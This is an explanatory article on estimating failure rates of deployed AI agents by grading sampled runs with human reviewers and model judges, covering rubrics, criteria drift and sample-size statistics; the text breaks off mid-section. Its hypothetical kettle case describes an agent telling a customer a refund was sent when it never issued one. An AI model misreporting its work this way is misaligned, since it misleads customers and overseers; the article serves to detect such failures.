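# Grading samples of live AI agent work with human reviewers and model judges

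## Why teams grade samples of live agent work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. It works through a task in several steps, choosing at each step which tool to call or what to write. Companies use agents to answer customers, prepare insurance approvals and sort through software incidents. A careful team releases an agent in stages, first to its own staff or a small share of customers and then to more people. Before each stage, someone has to judge how often the agent's live work is wrong, because server logs don't record this.

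Teams can estimate how much of an agent's live work fails by grading a sample of it. People, a language model, or both mark each piece as passed or failed against a written rule. Tests before release do part of this job without harming customers, but the real mix of requests only appears in live work. According to Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test suite that doesn't match how people really use the agent can create false confidence.

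### Runs, traces and failures that raise no error

A *run* is one complete piece of agent work for a user, from the request to the last action or message. Its *trace* is the stored record of that run: the messages, the tool calls, their results, and the final state of whatever the agent was supposed to change. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide for engineers, points out that vendors of monitoring software use "trace" in several senses. The final state matters because an agent's closing message is weak evidence of what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeded only if the database holds a reservation.

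When ordinary software fails, it often returns an error that sets off an alarm, as when a payment service cannot reach the bank. An agent can fail without causing an error. The model can write a fluent but false sentence, the server delivers it, and every tool call gets a response. Monitoring will miss the mistake unless somebody has built a check that compares the sentence with the facts.

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an agent for a $40 refund on a broken kettle. The trace shows that the agent looked up the order and the refund policy, then told the customer that the refund was on its way and should arrive within five days. But the agent never called the refund tool. The monitoring screen shows only a short conversation with two successful tool calls and no errors. The customer may not notice the missing refund until the following week, if at all.

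A few lines of code could catch this failure. Anthropic sketches a refund test that requires a call to the refund tool for no more than $100 and then looks for a processed refund in the final state. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study on a benchmark of simulated customer service, similarly recommends that for all agents that use tools, teams log every point at which the agent commits a change and decide in advance which types of request should end in one. It recommends this partly because model graders, at least the weaker ones in the study, mostly missed errors at the point of committing a change.

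Such checks are useful, but they cover only the failures that somebody thought of. A check that looks for a refund call would pass an agent that refunded the wrong order. Some refund requests should also be refused, and determining whether the customer was entitled to the money requires comparing the conversation with the policy. A check for database changes would miss a wrong answer about a warranty, because giving that answer doesn't change the database.

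More agents can now do the kind of damage seen in the kettle case. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, reports on a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI. In 2025, 52% of the teams that used agents let them write data, and a year later 89% did. Most respondents keep a person in the loop for those writes, but 24% let agents write without approval. Only 16% named tool-call failures when asked what they monitor in production. However, Notion's write-up of the same survey, *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, shows that respondents could pick at most three things they watch most closely, so more teams may monitor these failures. A monitor for failed tool calls would still have missed the kettle case, because the call never happened.

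### A running example

A hypothetical support agent handles 20,000 runs a week, of which 1,000 are refund requests. It fails in 3% of the 19,000 other runs (570) and 12% of the refund runs (120), for a total of 690 failed runs a week. Its *failure rate*, the share of all runs in a period that fail under the grading rule, is 690 out of 20,000, or 3.45%. Refund requests make up 5% of the runs but account for about 17% of the failures.

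A real team would know the 20,000 and the 1,000 from its own records. It would not know any of the failure figures.

### Why users' ratings cannot stand in for grading

Many products already ask users to rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings cost nothing to collect, but users rarely give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, over nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations containing some 36,000 turns, and they rated about 200 of the turns (0.6%), spread over about 120 conversations (2%).

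At a 2% rating rate, the invented support agent would still collect 400 rated runs a week. That is a respectable number, but the sample isn't random because users choose which runs to rate. Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and adds that it leans towards severe problems. Suppose customers rate 10% of the runs that went wrong and 2% of the runs that went well, and always rate correctly. The team would then see 69 bad ratings and 386 good ones, and would calculate a failure rate of 15%, more than four times the true rate.

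The bias can also run the other way. The customer with the broken kettle has just received a polite promise of money, and may well press thumbs-up. In some work, users can't know on the day whether the agent made a mistake. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes insurance agents whose mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Angry users therefore raise the rated failure rate while unaware users lower it, and a team can't tell from the ratings which effect is larger. Collecting ten times as many ratings with the same skew would make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

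*Reading Between the Lines* tries to get around the shortage by inferring users' feelings from what they type next. This covers about 67% of conversations, all except those where the user wrote only one turn. The gain in coverage is large, and the method may be a very good tool for finding trouble spots. It helps much less with the second problem, because users who don't know an answer was wrong won't sound annoyed.

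User ratings are still useful for finding problems that nobody on the team anticipated, and they come with real examples. To estimate a failure rate, though, the team has to choose runs at random, so that a failure the user never noticed is as likely to be graded as one that made the user furious. A random sample is also the first method hamel.dev lists for looking beyond user feedback.

### Three arrangements

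In the simplest arrangement, people called *reviewers* grade a sample of runs. An expert reviewer is qualified in the field the run concerns, such as a nurse for insurance approvals. Reviewers can weigh things that no fixed check covers, but they are slow, and experts are expensive, so nobody will read all 20,000 runs.

In the second arrangement, the grader is a *model judge*, a language model prompted to grade a run against a written rule. Engineers also call it LLM-as-a-judge or an autograder. A judge can read every run, or at least a great many, but it makes mistakes, which teams measure with two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly failed runs that the judge flags. The *false-flag rate* is the share of truly good runs that it flags. Measuring either rate requires knowing which runs truly failed, so in practice the team checks the judge against a *reference label*, the human verdict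 on a run after reviewers have settled any disagreement.

Give the support agent an invented judge that flags 80% of failed runs and 5% of good ones. In a typical week its verdicts fall out like this:

| | Runs | Truly failed | Failed runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 19,000 | 570 | 456 | about 922 |
| Refund runs | 1,000 | 120 | 96 | 44 |
| All runs | 20,000 | 690 | 552 | about 966 |

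The judge flags about 1,518 runs, or 7.6% of the total, when the true failure rate is 3.45%. It also misses 138 failed runs. It wrongly flags only one good run in twenty, but good runs outnumber failed ones by 28 to 1, so most of its flags are false. A team that reported the judge's raw count would think its agent fails more than twice as often as it does. With a judge that missed more failures and raised fewer false flags, the team could instead underestimate the failure rate.

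That is the reason to use the third arrangement, in which the judge grades more runs than people could and people grade a subsample of the same runs. The human grades show how often the judge errs in each direction, and the team can use them to correct the judge's count.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares a judge alone, people alone, and a related workflow that combines the two in production. The paper treats a completed task as the positive result, so its figures are converted here to treat a failure, meaning an uncompleted task, as the positive result. For one agent, the false-flag rate was 46% for the judge, 27% for people and 23% for the combination. Sensitivity, the share of failures caught, was about 87% for the judge, 65% for people and 85% for the combination, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.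 The combined workflow therefore caught about the same share of failures as the judge alone but raised fewer false alarms.

Those numbers need caution because the paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, and the percentages would fit a set as small as 78 tasks. Still, the human column shows that people working alone missed about a third of the failures when checked against independently reviewed labels, so one reviewer's first verdict can differ considerably from a reference label.

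### How teams evaluate agents now

Pan and colleagues give the fullest account of practice, based on data they collected between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses from people building agents and kept the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams, at organisations from start-ups to global enterprises, about how they built and checked their agents. In the survey, 74% relied on human checking, 52% used model judges, and 39% did both.

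Only 31 respondents answered that question, though, so 74% means 23 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the mid-eighties. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through events and their own professional networks. They say the results are not fixed estimates of prevalence.

Besides sample grading, the 74% also includes approval by experts, operators or end users before an agent's proposal is carried out, as when an engineer decides whether to apply a recommended fix. Among the deployed agents in the survey, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. When a person steps in on every run, the team gets a check on each one as part of the workflow. It loses that check when it gives the agent more freedom, which is probably when it most needs to know the agent's failure rate.

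All the interviewed teams that used model judges paired them with human review. In the process Pan and colleagues describe, the judge gives each response a confidence score, experts review the low-confidence cases, and the team randomly samples some of the confident ones for continued checking. One team they cite automates the preparation of insurance approvals for clinicians.

In this design, only the random spot checks let a person see runs that the judge confidently but wrongly passed. Experts who review only the doubtful cases see a skewed selection, much like a team that relies on ratings. The spot checks also let the team estimate a failure rate for all runs, provided it records how many it drew from each group.

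The newer survey that Yaron presented, which ran from mid-May to mid-June 2026, found similar results with many more respondents. When asked how they evaluate AI outputs, 61% chose manual review or "vibe checks" (an informal look at some outputs), 45% chose human preference feedback and 41% chose model judges, while 11% had no formal process. About 68% of respondents were at organisations of fewer than 100 people, and the question covered AI outputs in general, not just agents. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. Among organisations that run evaluations, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model judges.

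LangChain also asked about live work. Of the respondents with agents in production, 71.5% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, but only 44.8% evaluated live runs. A fair number of teams seem to store traces that would show their agents' failures, but do not systematically grade those traces.

The value of informal checks, or "vibe checks", is disputed. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners and defended vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. They have a good case when the aim is to discover what goes wrong, and the teams they studied often had little else to go on. However, a vibe check cannot produce a failure rate, because the reviewer has usually not chosen the outputs at random and may not apply the same standard from one day to the next. A second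 reviewer may apply a different standard, so the team has to define failure in writing before anyone counts failures.

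## Deciding what counts as a failed run

A *grading rule*, which engineers usually call a rubric, is a written set of criteria for whether a run passes or fails. To write one, a team has to decide whether to grade single replies or whole runs, whether to give a verdict or a score, how much the agent's method matters, and what the grader sees. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting the use of model judges, recommends choosing the criteria without regard to the grading tool. A team that starts from whatever a judge grades easily may measure tone of voice precisely but fail to measure how the agent handles refunds.

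### One reply or the whole run

A *turn* is one message from the user plus the agent's reply. Turns are quick to read, and a bad one shows an engineer where to look for the fault. Many faults in long conversations have little to do with the conversation's length. hamel.dev gives the example of a shopping bot that states the wrong return policy on the fourth turn, and may well give the same wrong answer if asked that question on its own.

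A team can't tell from the failure rate for turns how many customers had a bad experience. If 1% of turns were bad and bad turns occurred independently, about 7.7% of eight-turn runs would contain at least one. Real faults probably cluster, so there is no fixed conversion between the failure rates for turns and runs.

Some faults also show up only across several turns. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, by Kaiwen Luo and Ming Gao of Meta, lists several: the agent asks for something the customer has already given, contradicts an earlier commitment, or doesn't notice that the customer keeps repeating a request because nothing has helped. For example, "What is your order number?" is a good reply unless the customer typed the number two turns earlier.

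*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes similar faults in an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A grader who sees only the last reply can't tell whether the cart contains dairy. In another, the customer asks for a total, asks two questions about coffee, and then says to confirm the order. The grader has to go back three turns to check that the agent confirmed the right order at the right price.

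This agent's built-in judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Its rule had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed, such as losing track of the cart. The judge noted a cart or confirmation problem in 114 of 220 test conversations, and it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. None of them counted as a failure, because the team had based the final verdict only on crashes and a few hard-coded checks.

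Zhang, Wang and Lei partly blame turn-by-turn scoring, but their judge detected so many of these problems that the missing categories and the disconnected verdict seem to explain more of the misses. The test conversations also over-represented difficult multi-turn cases, so live traffic would probably contain fewer. Whatever the counts, there is still a case for grading whole runs, because the evidence for a cross-turn fault is spread over several messages. hamel.dev recommends giving one verdict on the whole conversation and noting the first thing that went wrong, which keeps most of the diagnostic value of grading turns. It also recommends continuing the trace after the agent hands the customer to a person. Otherwise, a run where the agent handed over too late, or without passing on the order number, can look like a success.

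### A verdict or a score

The guide on hamel.dev recommends pass-or-fail grades over a five-point scale because reviewers using a scale disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and need larger samples to detect a change. The guide labels these reasons as practitioners' opinions. A five-point scale can still separate a small slip from a serious failure and show gradual improvement.

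Some evidence suggests that scores are unsteady even when the same person gives them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate a research idea from 0 to 10 and then rate it again, typically about three weeks later. One person's rating had to change by more than about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. Research ideas are much vaguer than refunds, and the study didn't test pass/fail verdicts, so it shows a weakness of scores but doesn't prove that verdicts do better.

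The stronger argument is that a failure rate needs a yes or no for each run. If the average score rises from 3.9 to 4.1, nobody can tell from that how many customers still got the wrong amount of money. A team that grades on a scale would have to choose a cut-off to calculate a failure rate, and would then argue again about what separates a 2 from a 3.

A pass/fail verdict loses information unless the reviewer also records a reason. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not much use in legal research, because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which. hamel.dev suggests splitting quality into separate yes/no checks and passing a run only if it passes all of them. Under this rule, adding a check can lower the pass rate on a given set of runs but never raise it. hamel.dev also suggests grouping the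 checks by seriousness, so that a team can report failures that should block a release separately from ones it can accept.

### The result and how the agent got there

Customers care most about the result. hamel.dev advises asking experts whether an appointment now exists rather than whether the tool call succeeded. Grading the result also leaves the agent free to solve the problem in an unexpected way.

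*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark of 305 long computer tasks, makes the best case for also grading the process. Each task has about nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. If only the finished product counts, an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal scores zero, the same as one that fails at the first. An agent can also reach the right result by unacceptable means, which a check of the final state won't reveal.

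Process grading takes a lot of time, however. Annotators in the project spent 5 to 20 hours labelling every step of each task, though these tasks were far longer than a support conversation. It is also easier to judge consistently whether a step completed a subgoal than whether it made progress. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.94 for completing a subgoal and 0.87 for making progress, both of which are high.

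For a failure rate, it makes sense to grade the result and the few steps that the agent must always or never take. According to hamel.dev, a technically valid tool call is wrong if the customer never approved the action. A business may also require an identity check before any money moves. Wasted effort is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but still took more than 50 irrelevant steps. Those steps cost the company money, but a team can track that cost separately from the failure rate unless the delay hurt the customer.

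### What the agent got wrong and what nobody told it

Suppose a customer asks whether a blender can be returned after use and the agent can't answer. If the shop's return policy covers used blenders, the agent failed. If the shop never wrote a policy on used blenders, a better model wouldn't have helped. The specification by Luo and Gao separates the two cases because the company that runs the agent can fix the model but can only ask the shop for missing information.

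Graders first ask whether the agent completed all the customer's valid tasks and, if not, what prevented it. They then assign each conversation exactly one of seven end states. The table applies these states to the hypothetical support agent's 1,000 weekly refund runs. The examples and counts are invented, but the failures still total 120.

| End state | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | The customer gets the refund owed | 740 |
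| Partial resolution | The agent explains the policy and properly passes the refund to a colleague | 60 |
| Invalid conversation, handled well | The agent politely closes a spam message | 30 |
| Unfinished conversation, handled well | The customer leaves before giving an order number | 50 |
| Model-capability gap only | The agent promises a refund and never issues it | 70 |
| Knowledge-coverage gap only | The shop never supplied a policy for used goods | 30 |
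| Both gaps | The policy is missing and the agent makes one up | 20 |

The first headline rate, the *model success rate*, is 1 minus the share of conversations with a model-capability gap, here 1 − 90/1,000, or 91%. The second, the *knowledge coverage rate*, is 1 minus the share with a knowledge-coverage gap, here 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%. The two gap shares, 9% and 5%, add up to 14%, but only 12% of the runs failed, because the sum counts the 20 runs with both gaps twice.

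The rule also has to define the denominator. If the team dropped the 80 invalid and unfinished runs, the same 120 failures would give a failure rate of 13%. A team that copies this scheme has to decide whether a partial resolution counts as a pass, which may depend on whether the agent could have done the rest.

Judges in this system answer small questions, such as whether the agent invented a fact, acted correctly, followed the business's procedure or lacked information, and fixed logical rules combine the answers into an end state. Any one of several faults by the agent counts as a model-capability gap. "Model-capability gap only" is harder to establish, because the system must find a fault by the agent and also correctly find that no information was missing. If each finding were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 81% of the time. Luo and Gao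 consider this attribution the hardest part of their scheme to measure, and in their first audit the judges detected model-capability gaps no better than chance.

The split still seems worth making. van der Maden and colleagues found practitioners who had collected plenty of evaluation results but couldn't act on them, because they didn't know whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. The cause determines who has to fix the problem, but for a release decision both kinds of gap should count as failures, since the customer leaves without help either way.

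### What the grader gets to see

An agent's statement that "We ship to that address in three days" can be true for one shop and made up for another, so a grader needs the shop's own delivery terms to check it. Luo and Gao keep such facts in a single record with numbered versions, and every judge reads from it, so two judges can't grade the same conversation against different facts.

Human reviewers and the model judge need the same facts. For a refund, both should have the policy as it stood on the day of the run, the tool results, and the state of the order before and after. If a reviewer opens today's policy while the judge works from last month's, they may disagree about the run, and the team could spend a day rewriting the judge's prompt when the fault is an old document.

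However, hamel.dev warns that extra material can make a judge worse and recommends supplying only what each check requires. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the team first works out what a reviewer needs to decide a given check, then gives the judge at least that.

Because the reviewer and the judge share the same evidence, an error in the stored policy will lead both to pass a wrong answer, and their agreement will look reassuring. They also cannot see facts missing from the record, such as whether the kettle was really broken or whether the customer gave up and phoned the shop. Some harm appears only after grading. A refund to a closed card may bounce a week later, and the insurance mistakes described in the interviews by Pan and colleagues surfaced only as later losses.

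A sensible rule is therefore to judge the agent on the information it had or could have looked up. If a customer lied about the kettle and the agent followed the policy, the run passes. The failure rate then includes only failures that graders can detect from the evidence available at the time. A team can catch some of the others by waiting a few days to grade, until refunds have settled, and by later checking the graded runs against complaints and disputed payments.

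### A rule for refunds

Here is a short rule for the invented support agent. A refund run passes only if all four statements are true:

1. The agent granted the refund, refused it or handed the request to a colleague, as the policy in force that day required.
2. The payment record shows exactly the refund owed, for the right order, or none if the shop owed none.
3. Everything the agent told the customer about the refund matches the policy and the payment record.
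4. The agent checked the customer's identity before it moved any money.

A reviewer who can't decide from the evidence marks the run "can't tell", and a second person looks at it. The team reports how many runs remain undecided, because quietly dropping them would change the failure rate.

In the first run, a customer wants $25 back for a lamp that arrived cracked. The agent checks her identity, but its first refund call times out. It looks up the order, sees no refund, tries again and succeeds, then tells her the correct amount and date. The run passes because the rule doesn't penalise the extra steps.

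The second customer has bought two pairs of headphones, one for $45 and one for $80. Early on, he says the $80 pair is broken. Several turns later, the agent refunds $45 and tells him it has refunded his headphones. Each message reads well on its own, and the agent did issue a refund, but the run fails the second statement.

The third run is borderline. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the carrier's record shows delivery 32 days ago. The customer says the carrier left the parcel with a neighbour, who brought it round four days later. The agent grants the $60 refund. One reviewer passes the run because the customer had the goods for only 28 days, and another fails it because the recorded date is past the limit. They disagree about what "delivery" means, not about when the neighbour came round, which the trace doesn't show. The manager who owns the policy decides that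 the carrier's date counts and that the agent must pass exceptions to a colleague. The run fails, and the team adds the ruling to the rule as an example.

### Why the rule changes, and what that does to the numbers

Nobody had thought about neighbours when they wrote the rule. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this common problem *criteria drift*. In the study, nine people graded a language model's attempts to pull names out of tweets, and they had to grade some answers before they knew which criteria to grade by. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most entries were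 proper nouns.

The study observed nine people doing one small task in sessions of little more than an hour, so it can't show how common this is. The hamel.dev guide describes the same pattern from teaching and practice, but Shankar helped compile it, so it isn't independent support. Gómez-Zará (2025) warns that the examples people happen to see can shape their criteria, when they should be working out why a criterion suits the data. For example, a team that reads ten angry refund conversations first may write a rule about tone.

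Graders' standards can also shift while the written criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen slipped one unchanged idea into both rounds of their study, and researchers' ratings of it rose by 0.44 points on average, a shift small enough to be chance. The team had used the first-round ratings to tune a system that selected ideas, and the system's apparent improvement in the second round disappeared after they corrected for that shift. They could make the correction only because the same idea was in both rounds. A team grading agent runs could do the same by slipping a few old runs into a later round.

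Teams can handle criteria drift by exploring runs before they count failures. Reviewers read a first batch of varied runs, write free notes about anything that seems wrong, and turn the notes into a rule. The team then freezes the rule and grades a fresh sample to measure the failure rate. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a software tool for a similar process, in which users repeatedly test and refine their criteria and apply them to a larger set only once they trust them.

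Later rulings will still change which runs count as failures. Suppose that 40 of the week's 1,000 refund runs involved late requests like the neighbour case, and reviewers had passed them all. Under the new ruling, refund failures rise from 120 to 160 and the overall failure rate from 3.45% to 3.65%, though the agent did the same work. Similarly, Luo and Gao note that editing the logical rules that combine the judges' answers in Meta's system can change the reported result on unchanged conversations.

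hamel.dev is relaxed about scores that stop being comparable, because it treats evaluations mainly as targets for improvement. A team that is deciding whether to widen a release can't be so relaxed, since it needs to know whether the agent got worse. It should number each version of the rule and have people regrade a stored sample of earlier runs under the new one. If the shop itself changed its policy, say from 30 days to 14, the earlier runs should still answer to the old policy.

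A team should also test its model judge on the human regrades before using it under the new rule. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can lose agreement with the intended human standard when policies or cases change. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough to fix this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two openly available model families. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them and the paper describes only a qualitative check. A stronger judge may also do better, but the gap is large enough to justify the test.

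## How many runs to review

The number of reviews a team needs depends on the decision it has to make. Roughly estimating how often an agent fails takes fewer reviews than showing that a new version is slightly better than the old one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that reviewers' grades are correct and that every run is equally likely to be sampled. Teams can often review fewer runs by sampling risky ones more heavily or by adding a model judge's scores, but both methods build on the same arithmetic.

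### Estimating a failure rate

Two random samples from the same week will rarely contain the same share of failures. The *standard error* measures how much that share typically varies from sample to sample. For a failure rate p and n reviewed runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% *confidence interval* as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a team drew many large samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Solving for n gives the number of reviews needed for a margin of d on either side:

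n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The hypothetical support agent fails in 3.45% of runs. For a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.0333 / 0.0001, or about 1,280 reviews. About 44 of the reviewed runs would be failures. Cutting the margin to half a point would take four times as many reviews, about 5,120.

A real team doesn't know p before it starts. It can grade a small first batch to estimate p roughly, or plan with a pessimistic guess. If it guessed 6%, it would plan about 2,170 reviews and end up with a narrower margin than it needed.

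Whether one point is narrow enough depends on the release limit. Suppose the team will widen the release only if the whole interval lies below 5%. With 44 failures in 1,280 runs, the interval runs from 2.4% to 4.4%, so the agent passes. With 51 failures, the interval would extend just past 5%. A random sample from this agent would contain 51 or more failures about one time in six. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents, proposes a third verdict of "inconclusive" for results that support neither a pass nor a fail. That would be the right verdict with 51 failures, and the team could then decide whether more reviews are worth the money.

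The sample of 1,280 would also include only about 64 refund runs, so the margin of error on the refund failure rate would be about eight points either way. Teams often sample such runs at a higher rate for this reason.

### Why "review 1% of traffic" is a poor rule

Monitoring tools make it easy to choose a percentage. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic*, a guide to its monitoring software, tells teams to set a sampling rate for automatic grading, check the estimated cost of a model judge, and lower the rate if needed. That controls the bill, but the precision then depends on how busy the agent happens to be. Here is what a 1% sample would give at different volumes if the true failure rate stayed at 3.45%:

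| Runs a week | Runs reviewed | Expected failures | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.7 | too few failures to calculate |
| 20,000 | 200 | 7 | ±2.5 points |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 69 | ±0.8 points |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 690 | ±0.25 points |

At 2,000 runs a week, about half of all samples would contain no failures. A staged release starts with low traffic, so a team that reviews a fixed percentage of runs gets the fewest reviews when it has to decide whether to expand the release. By the time the agent handles two million runs, the same percentage may give a far more precise estimate than anyone needs.

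The number of runs reviewed matters much more than the percentage. Reviewing 1,280 of 20,000 runs (6.4%) gives a margin of error of 0.97 percentage points, and reviewing 1,280 of two million (0.064%) gives 1.00. The first margin is slightly smaller because the team has seen a larger share of the week's runs, so less remains unknown. This reduction applies only to estimates about that week's runs. To predict how the agent will do next month, the team should ignore it.

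### Intervals when failures are rare

The usual interval relies on a normal approximation, which assumes that the sample's failure rate follows a bell curve. This works well with 44 failures but badly with one or two. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend other intervals for small samples.

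Suppose a team reviews 100 runs and finds one failure. The normal interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%. The lower end is impossible, but the bigger problem is that the upper end is below the agent's true rate of 3.45%. About one in seven samples of 100 runs from this agent would contain at most one failure, and every such sample would lead the team to put the rate below 3%.

The error arises because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a lucky sample also looks unusually precise. The *Wilson interval* instead tests each possible true rate. It keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that each possible rate would produce. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

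(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For one failure in 100 runs, this gives 0.18% to 5.45%. The *exact interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, works directly from the probability of each possible number of failures and gives 0.03% to 5.45%. Either interval would have shown the team that the rate might be above 5%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with known true rates. At 100 observations, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The approximation is less accurate when failures are rare. For the hypothetical agent, a direct calculation shows that the normal interval would contain the true rate about 86% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 98%.

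*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail grades, based on simulations with 15 to 100 observations. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap at these sizes. This popular method repeatedly resamples the team's own data, and its intervals were too narrow in nearly all the simulations. It cannot help a team that found no failures, because every resample will also contain none.

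Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. The extra width may be worth accepting for a release decision, since the exact method guarantees at least the stated coverage. At 1,280 reviews, the choice hardly matters. With 44 failures, Wilson gives 2.6% to 4.6%, which is close to the normal interval, so the simpler normal formula is good enough for planning.

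### Ruling a failure out

Some failures, such as showing one customer another customer's address, are so serious that the team hopes to find none. If the true rate of such leaks is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the team sees none, the 95% upper limit on p is the rate that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

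With 300 clean runs, the exact upper limit is 0.99%, and the rule of three gives 1%. Both limits are one-sided because the team only cares how high the rate could be. Software that reports a two-sided 95% exact interval gives an upper limit of 1.22% for the same data, which can cause confusion when two people check each other's work.

Each failure found increases the number of runs a team must review to support the same claim. To keep the 95% upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software trained by trial and error, calculates that the looser claim of a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 test episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

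For the support agent, "below 1%" could still mean almost 200 leaked addresses a week. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, or two a week, the team would have to review about 30,000 runs without finding a leak, which is more than the agent handles in a week. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion clean executions to show by testing alone that a program's failure rate is below one in a billion. It proposes proving most of the program correct so that sampling only has to cover the rest. Nobody can prove a language model correct like that, but a team can write the order-lookup tool so that it only returns the logged-in customer's orders. This does more to prevent address leaks than any feasible number of reviews.

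The rule of three is also unsuitable for failures in general, because it applies only when a sample contains no failures. An agent that fails in 3.45% of runs has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

### Comparing two versions

A team that changes the agent's prompt or model will want to know whether the new version fails more often. Both failure rates are now uncertain, so the comparison takes more reviews than estimating one rate to a similar precision. The team also has to choose the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. At the common choice of 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of reviews for each version is:

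n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. If the old version fails in 3.45% of runs, the formula gives:

| New version's failure rate | Change | Reviews per version |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | doubled | about 640 |
| 1.725% | halved | about 1,325 |
| 4.45% | up one point | about 5,950 |

The number of reviews needed grows with the square of the precision, so small differences soon take too many reviews to detect. To detect a one-point rise in the failure rate, the team would have to review 11,900 runs across the two versions. That rise would mean 200 more failed runs a week, which the company might well care about, but human review alone is probably not a practical way to find it. Detecting a halving of the rate also takes about twice as many reviews as detecting a doubling, because a halving changes the rate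 by only 1.7 points.

Under the 1% rule, if each version handled 20,000 runs, the team would review 200 runs of each. It would then have only about a 35% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate, so finding no significant difference would be poor evidence that the new version was safe.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, similarly finds that identifying the best recovery action would take hundreds or thousands of executions per action when success rates differ by 5 to 10 points. Its method does not take into account that rare events vary less. Because of that lower variance, a support team looking for a five-point rise from 3.45% would need only about 350 reviews per version. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this kind of power calculation.

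A team that has already graded 1,280 runs of the old version can reuse those reviews, and then needs to grade only about 510 runs of the new one to detect a doubling. The old runs must come from comparable traffic, though. If they date from a quiet week and the new version launched during the Christmas returns rush, the difference may come from the customers' requests rather than the new version.

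Giving both versions the same requests can also help, because some requests are hard for any agent, and that shared difficulty partly cancels out when the scores are compared. In an example by Miller, two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so pairing them halves the variance of the difference (the paper reports a reduction of a third, but its own inputs give a half). In live work, each customer normally deals with only one version. The team could replay stored requests through both, but a recorded customer can't answer a new question from the agent, so replay works best for short runs.

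### Several runs from one customer

The formulas assume that each run tells the team something new. Five runs from one customer may not, especially if that customer keeps asking about the same faulty order. If the team samples m runs from each customer, and grades for the same customer's runs have a correlation of r, the required number of reviews grows by a factor called the *design effect*:
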